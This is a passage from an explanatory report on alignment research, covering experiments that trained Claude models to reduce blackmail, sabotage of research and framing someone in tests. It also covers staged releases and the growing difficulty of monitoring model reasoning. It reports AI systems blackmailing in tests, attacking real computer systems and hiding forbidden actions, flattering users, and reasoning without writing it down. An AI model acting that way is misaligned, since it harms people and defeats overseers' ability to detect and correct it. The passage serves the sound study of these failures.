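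Researchers first tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented situations similar to the tests. They then tried training it instead on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

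| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

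Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can therefore be risky, because it hides the symptom the test was meant to detect while the wider problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained partly on situations like the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from the tests it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

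However, the advice conversations differed from the other training data in their answers as well as their subject. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with 3% for training on better answers to test-like situations. On these tests, then, the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as training on a different kind of problem. The separate audits are better evidence that broad training helps.

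In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools that the model did not need also made its safety training carry over better to the blackmail tests.

These results do not really contradict those of Chen and colleagues. The automated researchers reduced a named failure and found that the improvement held on other tests, while Kutasov and colleagues asked whether training on a few situations improved behaviour much more widely. A company could use a list to find and measure failures but train on broader material, keeping some tests out of training so that they can still reveal problems. A hazard analysis could also have caught the gap that Kutasov and colleagues found in Claude's training. An analyst who asked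 where Claude might act would probably have listed tool use, and could have checked whether the training data included it.

### How far good behaviour carries over

Broad training can also omit things, because the advice conversations came from sections of Anthropic's constitution and so cover only the principles its writers thought to include. A written principle may also have little effect if the reward favours the opposite behaviour, as happened with OpenAI's rule against sycophancy. Kutasov and colleagues state that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour their tests do not detect.

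Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inner workings of its models to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. Lindsey's account is a strong reason not to rely on good judgement alone, though it does not refute the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over better than others.

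Gradual release is meant to catch harms that training misses, but it works only if the trial includes enough users, lasts long enough, and measures something that would reveal the harm. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but the group's ratings made the model look better. Suppose one user in 100,000 becomes dangerously dependent on a chatbot after a month. Among 500 million users, that is 5,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a trial that lasts a week will end before the harm appears.

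Monitoring is also getting harder in some ways. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Developers might be able to use such tools to detect that a model is flattering a user on purpose, but not that the user has stopped seeing friends. To learn that, they would have to ask users or follow them over time.
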